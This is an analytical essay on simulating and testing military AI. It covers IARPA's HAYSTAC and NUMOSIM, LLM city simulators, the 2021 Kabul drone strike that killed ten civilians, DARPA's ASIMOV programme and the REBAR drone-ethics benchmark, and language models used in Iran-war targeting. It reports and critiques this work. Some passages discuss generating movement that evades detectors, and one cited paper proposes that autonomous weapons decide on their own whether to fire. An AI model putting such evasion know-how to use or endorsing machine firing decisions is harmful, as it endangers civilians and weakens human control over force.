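IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, wants software that can find unusual movements in a population. ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023) announced the launch of the agency's HAYSTAC programme for this purpose. Real movement data don't come with labels showing who was doing something suspicious. IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) describes the agency's solution, which is to simulate a normal population, have some teams insert particular activities, and have other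 teams try to find them. The organisers know what was inserted, so they can score the results.

IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025) lists two goals for the end of the 44-month programme. Detectors should find 80 per cent of anomalous activity, and software should generate movement so normal that detectors find only 10 per cent of it. The testing plan also includes measuring false alarms, but IARPA's document sets no public target for them.

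False alarms could easily decide whether such a detector is useful. Take an invented city of a million people, 100 of whom are preparing attacks. A detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

people flagged = 80 + 1% × 999,900 ≈ 10,079

Only one flagged person in 126 is preparing an attack. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,500 for half of the flagged people to be attackers.

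*NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset that anyone can use to try this. IARPA funded the work, and the lead researcher's company, Novateur, is one of HAYSTAC's two main contractors. The team trained a neural network on a US travel survey to produce a plausible series of activities for each of 200,000 simulated residents of Los Angeles. The team then assigned the activities to real places in the city and calculated travel times between them. The dataset contains four normal weeks for training and four weeks with hidden anomalies for testing.

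In one example, an agent who normally arrives at an elementary school at 7:30 a.m. instead leaves home before 2 a.m., stays at a place called Silver Screen Sight and Sound until 1 p.m., and reaches the school at 2 p.m. About 380 of the 200,000 agents have some kind of anomaly.

Stanford and his co-authors tried three published detectors designed for buses and taxis. They measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen anomalous agent a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and the three detectors achieved between 50 and 52 per cent. A simple statistical test, which checked whether an agent had changed how often it visited each place, achieved 65 per cent for agents and 91 per cent for individual stops.

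Even this test would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Its average precision (roughly the share of flagged agents who are truly anomalous, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds) was 1.6 per cent, so about 98 of every 100 flagged agents would be normal. That precision is more than eight times what picking agents at random would achieve, and the test could help an analyst decide where to look first. Newer detectors designed for people may do better.

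An anomaly also does not establish that someone is a threat. Flagging the agent at Silver Screen Sight and Sound counts as a correct detection because the researchers changed his schedule. A real person with the same schedule might have taken a second job. HAYSTAC can test whether software detects a change in routine, but people who use the software for targeting would need separate evidence of what the change means.

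### Language models as city dwellers

Several research teams now use language models to decide what simulated people do. A program describes an agent's job, income, mood and surroundings, and the model chooses the next activity. According to the survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), models can generate reasons for a trip, such as going to a ramen restaurant out of hunger, and more detailed personal profiles make the results more realistic. A language model might suggest that a man carries water home when the supply fails, which could address one weakness of the older simulations.

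Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, compared two simulators of this kind, AgentSociety and CitySim, with the movements of real people in greater Paris and Shanghai. They rebuilt CitySim from its published description because its code is not public. In each city, they simulated about 500 agents whose homes and workplaces matched those of real residents.

The agents' days looked sensible, and the simulators reproduced some general patterns, such as many short trips and few long ones, but the details were often badly wrong. Santos and colleagues measured how much the simulated trip lengths would have to change, on average, to match the real ones. In Shanghai, this was 8.7 kilometres for AgentSociety and 4.0 for CitySim, while two separate samples of real residents differed by only half a kilometre. Part of the problem was that AgentSociety could choose destinations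 from the whole map, so it might send a hungry agent to a distant place that had nothing to do with food.

In Paris, AgentSociety's agents tended to visit the right areas, but their activity often peaked 3 to 12 hours off. A tester using such a population might underestimate the risk of a noon strike near a market, because the simulated market could be nearly empty at noon and busy at midnight.

More elaborate agents did not solve this. CitySim, which gives its agents personal goals and hobbies, produced more realistic trip lengths, but its agents also spent too long at home. In Shanghai, the error in how long people stayed in one place was about 5 hours with AgentSociety and 36 with CitySim. *TrajGenAgent* (2026) similarly describes the output of many prompt-based methods as plausible but poorly calibrated in time and space. Developers can instead train a language model further on real movements,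 which should help if they have enough data.

### Eight hours over Kabul

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. The Americans expected another attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, described what happened next in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In 36 hours, leaders at the airport and the team that would carry out the strike received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some of them conflicting. A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. The military sent as many as six drones to watch a compound it associated with ISIS-K, and a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m.

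The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. The team followed him for the rest of the day. McKenzie's account and later investigations together give what the team thought it saw and the likely explanation.

| Time | What the drones showed | How it looked to the strike team | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Someone at the watched compound hands over a bag | Similar to the earlier airport attack | A colleague's laptop |
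| 9:35 | Three men enter another compound | Part of a suspicious route | The aid group's office |
| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs | Consistent with a report, received at about that time, of an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies | Aid workers at their office |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Several men load the car | Explosives | Water containers |
| 16:51 | A man approaches the parked car | An accomplice | Ahmadi's cousin |
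| 16:53 | A large fireball follows the missile | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

Ahmadi had parked at his home, three kilometres from the airport. The missile killed him, his cousin Naser and eight others. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, lists them by name. Three of the eight were Ahmadi's children, aged 20, 16 and 10, and the other five were aged between two and seven.

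The New York Times reconstructed the day and identified the water and the laptop, according to a summary by IRE (2021), an association of investigative journalists. The newspaper visited the scene twice and found no evidence of the second explosion that the military had reported (*Times investigation*, 2021). Officials told the newspaper that they knew little about who the driver was but had been sure he was a threat, according to The Times of Israel's *US drone strike mistakenly targeted Afghan aid worker carrying water*.

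Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike for the Pentagon with a team that interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law. He told reporters, in remarks quoted by Janes, that he had no reason to doubt the underlying intelligence. The error was probably in linking that intelligence to the specific house and car.

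The public can check little of this. Said's full report is classified, and The Intercept (2021) criticised the one-page summary the Pentagon released. In 2023, The New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages of a separate Central Command investigation after suing for them, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, because the team had watched the car for eight hours. But he also said that the military did not have "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Both statements can be true, because eight hours of video don't show whether a man does the same things every day, which an analyst would need to know to recognise an ordinary commute. The detectors in *NUMOSIM* learned from four weeks of normal movement, 84 times as long.

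Said told reporters that at least one child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would have had to look very hard to notice. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls this reading remarkably generous, since critics had complained for two decades that American air strikes killed children. It also cites press reports that CIA analysts, who were not sitting with the strike team, had seen signs of children but that their warning came too late.

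### What a simulator would have needed

A programmer who knew the whole story could easily simulate Ahmadi's day, but it is harder to include such a day before anyone has made the mistake. The published city simulations would not include one. The agents in the simulation by Amiri and his co-authors need food, shelter, money and friends, but they don't run out of tap water. *NUMOSIM* records the place, start time and end time of every stop, but not what a person is carrying.

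A better simulation could still have helped the strike team judge its evidence. Bayes' rule shows how. For each clue,

new odds that the driver is a bomber = old odds × (share of bombers who show the clue / share of other drivers who show it)

Suppose, for illustration, that the team starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the driver is a bomber, then sees three independent clues, such as the bag, the containers and the stops to pick up other men. If 90 per cent of bombers and 10 per cent of other drivers show each clue, each clue multiplies the odds by nine, and the chance rises to about 42 per cent. But if 60 per cent of other drivers in Kabul show each clue, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the chance rises to only about 0.3 per cent.

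Confirmation bias amounts to using the first calculation when the second is correct. The missing figure is the share of ordinary drivers who load containers or hand over bags. A population simulation that is accurate about what people carry could supply it, once someone had observed enough drivers in Kabul. The car, a Corolla, was a weak clue because Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, according to Just Security.

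Another difficulty is that a simulated city, like the scene file for the convoy of trucks, records in advance who is a civilian and who is a fighter. The team in Kabul didn't know this. A useful test would supply only what the team had: more than 60 reports and video from above, but no history of the driver. As with Patriot, it would also have to include the people who make the decision. A test that began with a correctly labelled bomber might accurately measure whether the missile would hit his car, but it could not reproduce the team's mistake of taking a civilian for a bomber.

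Testers could also search for such mistakes directly with adaptive stress testing, the method used to find the most likely path to an aircraft collision. They would look for the most likely day of civilian activity that a targeting system rates as hostile. The search would vary an agent's errands, passengers and cargo, favouring changes that are common among real residents. It might find a case like the aid worker's even if no tester had thought of it, provided the simulation allowed agents to carry water.

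The Kabul case also shows the risk of assuming that combat records are correct when using them to train or test software. The military initially described the strike as a success, although Central Command acknowledged within hours that civilians might have died. On 10 September, investigations by The New York Times and The Washington Post, covered in Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021), challenged the official account. McKenzie admitted the mistake a week later. A developer who had collected the military's labels in the first days of September would have recorded Ahmadi's route as that of a bomber. Software trained on that record would learn to repeat the error, and a simulator validated against it would appear more accurate if it reproduced the error. Where few journalists can reach the scene of a strike, some of these labels may never be corrected.

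### When war changes everyone's routine

Population simulations are based mostly on peacetime data, but war changes how people move. IARPA notes in its 2022 article on HAYSTAC that people flee attacks while rescuers move towards them, and that damaged roads and bridges force everyone else to find new routes. During unrest, health and basic needs take priority over work and recreation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove millions of people from their homes within weeks, a movement that a simulation of ordinary weekdays in American cities would not produce.

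Displacement would also undermine the best detector in *NUMOSIM*. The visit-rate test relies on people not substantially changing how often they go to each place. Suppose fighting drives 200,000 people from their homes in the invented city of a million, and the detector flags all of them because they have stopped visiting their usual shops and workplaces. Even if the software works as designed and still finds 80 of the 100 attackers, only about one flagged person in 2,500 would be an attacker.

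The data used to check realism can have the same gap. Santos and colleagues selected residents who had a fixed home and workplace so that they could compare them with simulated agents who had both. In Paris, this reduced the share of people who often explore new places from 27 per cent in the full dataset to 15 per cent in the sample. The selection makes sense for studying commuters, but it would exclude a refugee who sleeps in a different flat every few nights.

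Developers can update a simulation with wartime phone data if the networks still work and the developers account for people who have lost their phones or switched them off. They can also stress-test the targeting software by simulating closed bridges, emptied districts and water cuts, then checking whether the software starts to flag large numbers of civilians. Estimating how many civilians a strike on a particular street would kill is harder, because yesterday's data may already be out of date.

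People also respond to the weapon itself. McKenzie said that surveillance aircraft overhead often suppress the activities of groups such as ISIS-K. Civilians can hear drones too. Some may go indoors, and others may run to fetch their children, which could look like an attempt to escape. If simulated people ignore the drone, the simulator may put them in the wrong place at the moment of the strike, and it never tests whether the software can tell a frightened parent from a fleeing fighter. A programmer can add these reactions, but nobody can ethically run an experiment to measure how common each one is.

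In Kabul, even a precaution depended on predicting ordinary behaviour. The team waited to strike until the car had stopped, partly to reduce the danger to civilians. This might have protected other drivers on an open road, but Ahmadi stopped at home, where children came out to greet him. A simulation that included traffic but not families would have supported the same timing.

Fighters may respond by imitating civilians. IARPA's goal of generating movement that detectors find only 10 per cent of the time is a good test of this, because the movement is designed to evade detection. If the programme reaches that goal, a fighter who moves like the generated agents would escape detection nine times out of ten. A developer could lower the detection threshold to catch more such fighters, but if fighters and civilians move alike, this will flag civilians at almost the same rate.

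### A civilian layer for the targeting map

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon set up new offices to reduce civilian harm, including the Army-run Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's new name) *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) states that the centre's staff observed large Army exercises and found a "ubiquitous gap" in how realistically they represented civilians. The exercises train people rather than software, but they have the same weakness as a simulator without families. Officers who practise in empty cities get little experience of how civilians affect an operation.

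The centre responded by developing a civilian-environment layer for the Maven Smart System, the AI-enabled software that American headquarters use to display the battlefield and manage targets. The layer adds data about civilians to commanders' shared map to support targeting, intelligence and planning. The centre also built a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyse these data.

The Kabul strike is a strong argument for such a layer. The strike team did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American aid group, according to Just Security, although the United States had been in the city for twenty years. If the office had appeared on the team's map, someone could have asked why a suspected bomber was spending hours there, or telephoned the aid group. Unlike a simulation of a whole city, the layer does not have to predict human behaviour, and an address is often enough.

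The address still has to reach the people who need it. Just Security reports that in 2015 an American aircrew attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by an international aid organisation, killing more than forty people. The hospital's protected status was known, but the Air Force had failed to ensure that the crew had the no-strike list and used it properly. A layer that every headquarters can see would reduce this risk, but it would not eliminate confirmation bias. An analyst who already believes that a driver is a bomber may see a visit to an aid office as cover. An up-to-date map of clinics and offices also would not show that children had walked into a courtyard.

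The Department of War reports that, during an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, the AI assistant let one civil affairs staff section cut its time for validating information about civilians by 97 per cent. Three Army corps then asked for improved versions. A defence official told The Intercept (2026) that the civilian-environment tool provided a "better layer of protection" for people in war zones.

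Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, point out in *Testing the Limits* that nobody has independently verified the 97 per cent figure and that saving time is different from being accurate. They worry that a tool for protecting civilians could end up mainly speeding up targeting. The department's report gives no error rate from the exercise, so it is unclear whether the staff validated the same information just as well in less time or accepted mistakes they would previously have caught.

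A fairly simple experiment could tell these apart. Testers could plant errors in a set of civilian records, such as a clinic that has moved or a school marked as a warehouse, and have some staff check them with the assistant and others without it. If both groups found the same errors, the time saved would be a real benefit, especially if staff used that time to examine more targets. This would also matter legally because, as Shoker and Dorsey argue, technology that makes more precautions feasible can raise the standard by which others judge an attacker's conduct.

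The centre's staff fell from about 40, including contractors, in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, leaving far fewer people to run such experiments. The department's report calls this a cut of approximately two thirds, though its figures show a cut of more than three quarters. In June 2025, *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) put the centre's former staff at roughly 30 and reported that the Army had closed it and moved its work into other policy offices. The department says it kept the centre operating throughout the fiscal year. Formal closure would require approval from Congress, according to Stars and Stripes (2025).

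The Pentagon also stopped developing a data platform for collecting information on civilian harm across the armed forces, and the centre began looking for a substitute among existing systems. Without such a record, a tester who counts civilian deaths in a thousand simulated strikes has much less real data to compare the results with.

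## REBAR: a simulated benchmark for legal and ethical conduct by drones

Better records of civilian harm would help testers check whether simulated strikes kill a realistic number of people, but testers would still have to decide when to count a death, or the risk of one, against the system. DARPA is paying several teams to turn such decisions into scores. In May 2026 one team published REBAR, the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, with a trial on a simulated drone. The drone recognised people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets that had civilians nearby.

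### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

REBAR comes from a DARPA programme called ASIMOV, for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. (A separate benchmark, also called ASIMOV, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests the models that control robots on written dilemmas.) DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December, awarded to Kitware, CoVar, Lockheed Martin, RTX's research centre, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The teams develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it, but they do not build weapons.

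DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), describes two 12-month phases. DARPA wants levels of ethical readiness modeled on the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature a new technology is. It chose autonomous weapons as the first application because it considers them the hardest.

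DARPA set two targets for the first phase. For coverage, a benchmark should be able to score 80 per cent of the scenarios it covers in theory. For repeatability, it should return the same score in 68 per cent of trials when testers change a scenario slightly. Both targets rise to 95 per cent in the second phase.

A benchmark could meet these targets and still give wrong scores. A bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms would have perfect coverage and repeatability. DARPA's table defines repeatability as returning the "correct" level, but its worked example measures only how many scores agree. To check correctness, testers would need an independent measure of ethical conduct, such as a system's record in the field, which is hard to get before the system is in use.

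Some critics object to the choice of contractors. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that the awards read like a satirical headline, because RTX also makes weapons. Peter Asaro, vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied that contractors decide the ethical terms for their own weapons anyway. To guard against this conflict of interest, a government team evaluates the programme's benchmarks and an outside group advises on ethics and law.

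Asaro's main objection was that ethics isn't quantitative, and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. This is a better argument against building a virtuous machine than against testing one, because a benchmark only has to detect conduct that a commander would reject. It is uncertain whether a benchmark can do even that. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

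### From five principles to 135 observables

Kitware, an American software company, leads the team behind REBAR and received $3.9 million for the work, according to Kitware (2024). Its partners include the University of Pennsylvania and Duality AI, which makes the Falcon simulator.

The team started from the Pentagon's five principles, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These are too general for a computer to check, so the team broke them down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 observables, which a program can look up in the record of a simulated flight. To illustrate, "responsible" might be broken down into exercising care, then holding back near bystanders, and finally the distance between a marked target and the nearest civilian.

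To test a drone, the user describes a scenario in words. A language model combined with explicit rules converts the description into simulator settings, such as the time of day, the rain and the drone's altitude, and works out how difficult the scenario is. REBAR then generates many variants and runs them in a photorealistic simulator. Other programs search the logs for the observables and calculate scores.

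REBAR needs access to the drone's internal steps as well as its actions, so that testers can distinguish a drone that failed to detect a bystander from one that detected him and marked the target anyway. They can then tell whether the drone needs better recognition or a better rule. This access was easy to arrange in the trial, but suppliers of commercial software may not want to give it to testers.

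The people who write the breakdown make most of the ethical judgements, before any simulation runs. The five principles do not include distinction, proportionality or precautions, so they also decide how those duties affect the score. Some principles concern things that testers cannot observe in any flight. DARPA's example for "traceable" is that developers used transparent and auditable methods, which a tester would have to check by reading documents.

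### The easiest condition sets the difficulty

REBAR rates the difficulty of each setting and gives the whole run the lowest of these ratings:

difficulty of the run = lowest rating among its settings

For example, a flight five hours from solar noon, with rain level 1, fog level 2 and an altitude setting of 3k, has a difficulty of 20 because rain level 1 is rated 20, the lowest of the four ratings. If the rain rises to level 2 and the fog falls to level 1, the difficulty is still 20, but now because of the fog.

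This rule stops a supplier from claiming that a drone can handle hard conditions when only one of them was hard, because every setting in a run with a difficulty of 80 is rated at least 80. Low difficulties are much less informative. If dense fog were rated 90, a flight through dense fog with rain level 1 would still have a difficulty of 20, as would a flight in which every condition was easy.

The rule therefore hides combined failures like those caused by jamming in Ukraine. If a drone lost satellite positioning and its video link at the same time in bright sunshine, and sunshine had the lowest rating, REBAR would label the run easy.

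"Ethical" difficulty is also an odd name for these ratings. Rain, fog and altitude mostly affect how well the drone can see, while a command post next to a school poses a hard legal question even on a clear day. In its call for proposals, DARPA said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they recognise objects. REBAR also has settings for civilians, which come closer to that aim.

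### A failure that raises the score

In the team's worked example for scoring, the drone passes every observable in the first run and scores 30. In the second run, it fails the easiest observable yet scores 50, apparently because the failed observable drops out of the calculation and the next easiest sets the score.

| | Observables passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 3 of 3 | 30 |
| Second run | 2 of 3, failing the easiest | 50 |
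| Both runs | 5 of 6, or 83% | 40 on average |

REBAR gives this drone a score of 40 with 83 per cent confidence. A drone that passed everything in both runs would score 30 with 100 per cent confidence, so a buyer who ranked the two by score would choose the worse drone.

The effect can be much larger. If the hardest observable had a rating of 70, a drone that passed only that one would score 70, with a confidence of 33 per cent. The team publishes both numbers together, so a careful reader would notice that something was wrong. But a buyer comparing ten drones may well start with the score, because it looks like a mark.

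A safer rule would give a drone credit for a level only if it had also passed everything easier, which is how readiness levels normally work. Under that rule, the second run would score below 30.

The word "confidence" could also mislead readers. In REBAR, it means the share of observables that the drone passed, so "pass rate" would be a clearer name. In statistics, confidence describes how much a result could owe to chance, and more trials make an estimate more precise. REBAR's figure is 83 per cent whether the drone passes five checks out of six or 500 out of 600. If the checks were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true pass rate would run from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent with six checks, and from about 80 to 86 per cent with 600. Checks within one flight are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

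Merging the observables into one figure could also hide a serious failure. A drone that always marked targets next to bystanders but passed the other 134 observables would have an overall pass rate of over 99 per cent. In the trial, the team avoided this by scoring each attribute separately. But in the second phase of ASIMOV, DARPA wants the teams to cut the number of inputs to their benchmarks while keeping 90 per cent of the coverage. A team that removed the inputs that rarely changed the score could lose a check that matters only in a few dangerous scenes.

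### What the trial found

The simulated drone receives the approximate locations of its targets, their order of priority, and how old the information is. It flies to the area, searches it in parallel strips, and identifies and marks what it finds. Before it engages a target, it needs a sufficiently confident detection, views from several angles, and the same label in consecutive video frames. In one demonstration, two runs differed only in the order of priority, and the drone chose a different route in each.

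The team generated 215 configurations with 12 levels of difficulty and scored five of the 43 attributes. The drone did well at classifying civilians and their vehicles, classifying enemy forces, and detecting objects in general. It also had a high mission success rate. On the fifth attribute, holding back from marking targets near bystanders, its pass rate was low, even at low difficulty. The team concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where bystanders are likely to be present.

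This result is useful because a buyer who looked only at recognition and mission success would have judged the drone very good. Because the drone usually recognised civilians, its main problem was probably that it took no account of them when marking a target. The engagement conditions support this explanation, since they concern only the target and not anyone beside it. A careful reader of the software might have predicted the fault, but the trial showed that it appeared often and in many different scenes.

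The benchmark needs a mission score as well as a bystander score because a drone that never marked anything would always hold back near civilians but fail every mission.

The finding that the drone failed "even in easy settings" needs some care because REBAR counts a run as easy if it has at least one easy condition. Some of these runs may have been hard in other ways. But the drone's weakness near bystanders appeared across the difficulty levels, so the team's warning doesn't depend on how the runs were labeled.

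The number of configurations is harder to explain. The team writes that it sampled unique combinations of the listed settings, which are four directions of approach, two levels of concealment, three civilian densities and three civilian proximities:

4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations

That is only about a third of the 215 runs the team reports. A further setting with three values, perhaps for weather or altitude, would bring the total to 216. The trial may have varied such a setting, and so covered more conditions than those listed, or it may have repeated the listed conditions with small random differences, and so covered fewer than 215. If there were no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.4 per cent for 215 independent runs, but about 4 per cent for 72. Spreading 215 runs evenly over 12 levels would leave about 18 for each, enough to show only that the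 failure rate at that level was below about 15 per cent.

None of this weakens the finding about bystanders, because a few runs are enough to find a frequent fault. It matters more for the four attributes on which the drone did well, because someone might take those scores as evidence that mistakes are rare.

### Civilians as a density and a distance

REBAR includes civilians, which is an advantage over the dogfight simulator and the Patriot tests, but the listed settings represent them mainly by density and distance. The densities are 313.3, 390.1 and 453.3, without units. If these figures are proportional to the number of civilians, the busiest scene has only 45 per cent more civilians than the quietest. The number of people on a market street would differ far more between noon and two in the morning.

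The drone's good recognition scores also suggest that the simulated civilians and enemies looked different from each other. The trial was therefore closer to a war between uniformed armies than to a convoy of identical pickup trucks. Nobody in the listed settings carries water containers to a car or runs to fetch a child, so the benchmark could not reproduce the mistake in Kabul.

The trial was a stress test. Its 12 difficulty levels don't show how often each kind of scene occurs in a real operation, and the team did not present the trial as an estimate of how many civilians the drone would endanger in a month.

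The team reports no comparison with real flights. DARPA acknowledged in 2024 that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors pick up, and planned for the government to collect field data in the second phase to calibrate the simulators. The gap may matter less for this fault, because a drone that ignores bystanders it can see clearly in a simulator is unlikely to avoid harming them in dust and smoke. It would matter more for a future drone that passed the bystander test, because its success would depend on seeing the civilians, and the radar experiments showed how much recognition can deteriorate outside the simulator.

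CoVar's planned benchmark, GEARS, could reveal mistakes in REBAR. It would represent scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, and derive difficulty ratings from them, according to 24/7 Space News. However, Military Embedded Systems reports that CoVar will also use Duality's Falcon. If Falcon renders civilians too clearly, both benchmarks could make the same drone look safer than it is.

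Kitware's team says that writing the breakdown and the programs that search the logs takes a lot of work by people who understand both robotics and the military task. Language models might help, but the team says tying their output reliably to the task is still a challenge. The team also notes that the simulator can't measure some things a commander would care about, such as whether the physical kill switch works or whether an enemy could tamper with the drone.

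### The missing answer key for proportionality

In the trial, the simulator places the civilians, so it is easy to check whether the drone marked a target near one. But proportionality doesn't forbid every attack near a civilian. A drone that never marked such targets would be more cautious than the law requires, and an enemy who noticed could protect his vehicles by parking them beside houses.

A fixed safety distance is still a reasonable rule for a drone that can't judge military advantage. Like the flight limits on the X-62A, it uses a quantity the machine can estimate, so a developer could enforce it with a separate filter. Commanders could then decide for themselves about any targets the drone refused to mark. But passing a test of this rule would show only that the drone obeys it, not that it can judge proportionality.

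To score that judgement, the benchmark would have to include the value of the target. The drone in the trial receives a priority ranking of targets, which might show that a radar matters more than a truck, but not how many civilian deaths destroying either would justify. DARPA's list of possible observables includes both a collateral damage estimate and the use of proportional force, but a simulator can supply only the estimate, as in Wood's example of the headquarters.

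DARPA suggests that testers might one day count ethical true and false positives, much as engineers do for recognition. This would require an agreed right answer in each case. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested experimentally how reliably people apply the proportionality principle. The participants included 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 234 military officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers works. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the experiment, summarises the experiment's argument as a claim that experts cannot reasonably converge on how many civilian deaths are acceptable. It concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance.

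This disagreement would affect the results of any benchmark that relied on experts. Suppose 60 per cent of experts consider a simulated strike excessive and 40 per cent consider it lawful. A panel of three experts, chosen at random and deciding by majority vote, would pass the drone about 35 per cent of the time, and a panel of nine about 27 per cent. The drone does the same thing in every case, so a supplier who could choose the panel could determine the result.

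Testers could restrict the benchmark to cases nearly everyone agrees on, such as levelling an occupied apartment block to destroy one empty truck. This would catch gross errors, but a drone could pass every case and still behave unpredictably in disputed ones.

*Unreliable Protection* also reports that the experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, did well on sensitivity, meaning that their answers responded to the relevant factors. Testers could check a drone for sensitivity without agreeing on an acceptable number of deaths. They could run a scene, then add bystanders or make the target less valuable while keeping everything else the same, and check that the drone did not become more willing to strike. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when they don't know the right answer but know how it should change. REBAR's generator of variants would suit it well. The method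 can't show whether the number of deaths a drone accepts is acceptable, so a drone that accepted 200 deaths for a truck and 150 for a motorcycle would pass.

Even with an agreed standard, the scorer would have to follow the Rendulic rule and ignore how the strike turned out. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) studied the temptation to judge military decisions by their results. A simulator strengthens this temptation because it shows the scorer the child behind the wall, whom the drone could not detect. REBAR's access to internal steps is an advantage here. If the log records what the drone had detected, a tester can score the decision on that evidence and treat the missed child as a separate question about the sensors.

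### Taking the commander out of the simulation

Another proposal, by Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, concerns how to combine measurements of proportionality once they exist, rather than how to make them. The three work at UNSW Canberra, in a school that also takes part in the university's ASIMOV project, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. They credit the US Department of Defense with part of the funding.

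If a simulator runs 10,000 scenarios with five ethical choices in each, a commander who spent a minute on every choice would need about 35 days without sleep. Akay and colleagues therefore propose involving people before the simulation, to design the ethical measures, and after it, when the commander chooses from a few remaining options. During the simulation, a formula would combine the measures automatically. They assume that someone has already found acceptable measures, and leave indicators for proportionality to future work.

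In their example, an autonomous weapon faces an approaching column of light armoured vehicles. They compare two groups of situations. In the first, protecting friendly troops is more prominent, and the average scores are 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality. The second is more ethically complex, with scores of 8 and 10. A weighted sum determines where it is better to use the weapon:

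overall score = w × force protection + (1 − w) × proportionality

The researchers tried three ways of calculating the weight w, using 1,200 values drawn from a distribution instead of running a simulator.

| Basis for the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the simulated results | 54% | 46% | 9.94 | 8.92 |
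| Disagreement with a human expert | 7% | 93% | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference in information between the attributes | 50% | 50% | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The ranking depends on the method. The first group ranks higher whenever force protection gets more than about 46 per cent of the weight. Akay and colleagues reasonably take the reversal as evidence that human judgement matters, but the formulas also have problems.

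The researchers want to give less weight to an attribute that varies equally in both groups, because it does little to distinguish them. Their first method measures this with entropy, which is highest when the variation is equal, so the formula as written gives such an attribute more weight. The second method gives an attribute more weight the further its simulated variation is from an expert's expectation. For proportionality, the expert expected the variation to split 10 to 90 between the two groups, and the simulation produced a split of 20 to 80. If the expert had predicted the split exactly, proportionality would have had no weight. When there are only two attributes, the third method weights them equally, whatever the simulation produces.

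Basing weights on variation also fits the law poorly. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties remain high across all scenarios, they contribute less to the decision and should have less weight. This makes sense for choosing between two options that would kill the same number of people, but not for deciding whether to attack at all, because the law may forbid both. Keeping proportionality as a separate test, as REBAR does with its bystander score, would at least show the commander that every option had failed that test.

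The researchers leave the final choice to a human commander, who could reject all the options. But they also suggest that an autonomous weapon could itself run such simulations, calculate the weights and make the final decision on whether to fire, with or without a human expert's expectations to guide it.

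## Language models choosing targets in simulated conflicts

American forces have already used language models to help choose targets in a war, although officers still approved the strikes. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 38 days. They struck more than 1,000 on the first day, including a primary school in the southern city of Minab.

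Two public tests have examined how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts. The first appeared four months before the war, and the second used satellite photographs of the Minab school.

### What language models did in the Iran war

American planners used the Maven Smart System, the targeting software for which the Army's civilian protection centre developed its map layer. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources. It also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, although the company and the Pentagon were by then in a contract dispute.

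Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a smaller role, putting intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Shoker and Dorsey write that language models identified and prioritised targets. According to benvanroo, in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a personal newsletter, image-recognition software trained on at least four million labelled military objects was searching satellite and drone pictures before Claude was introduced.

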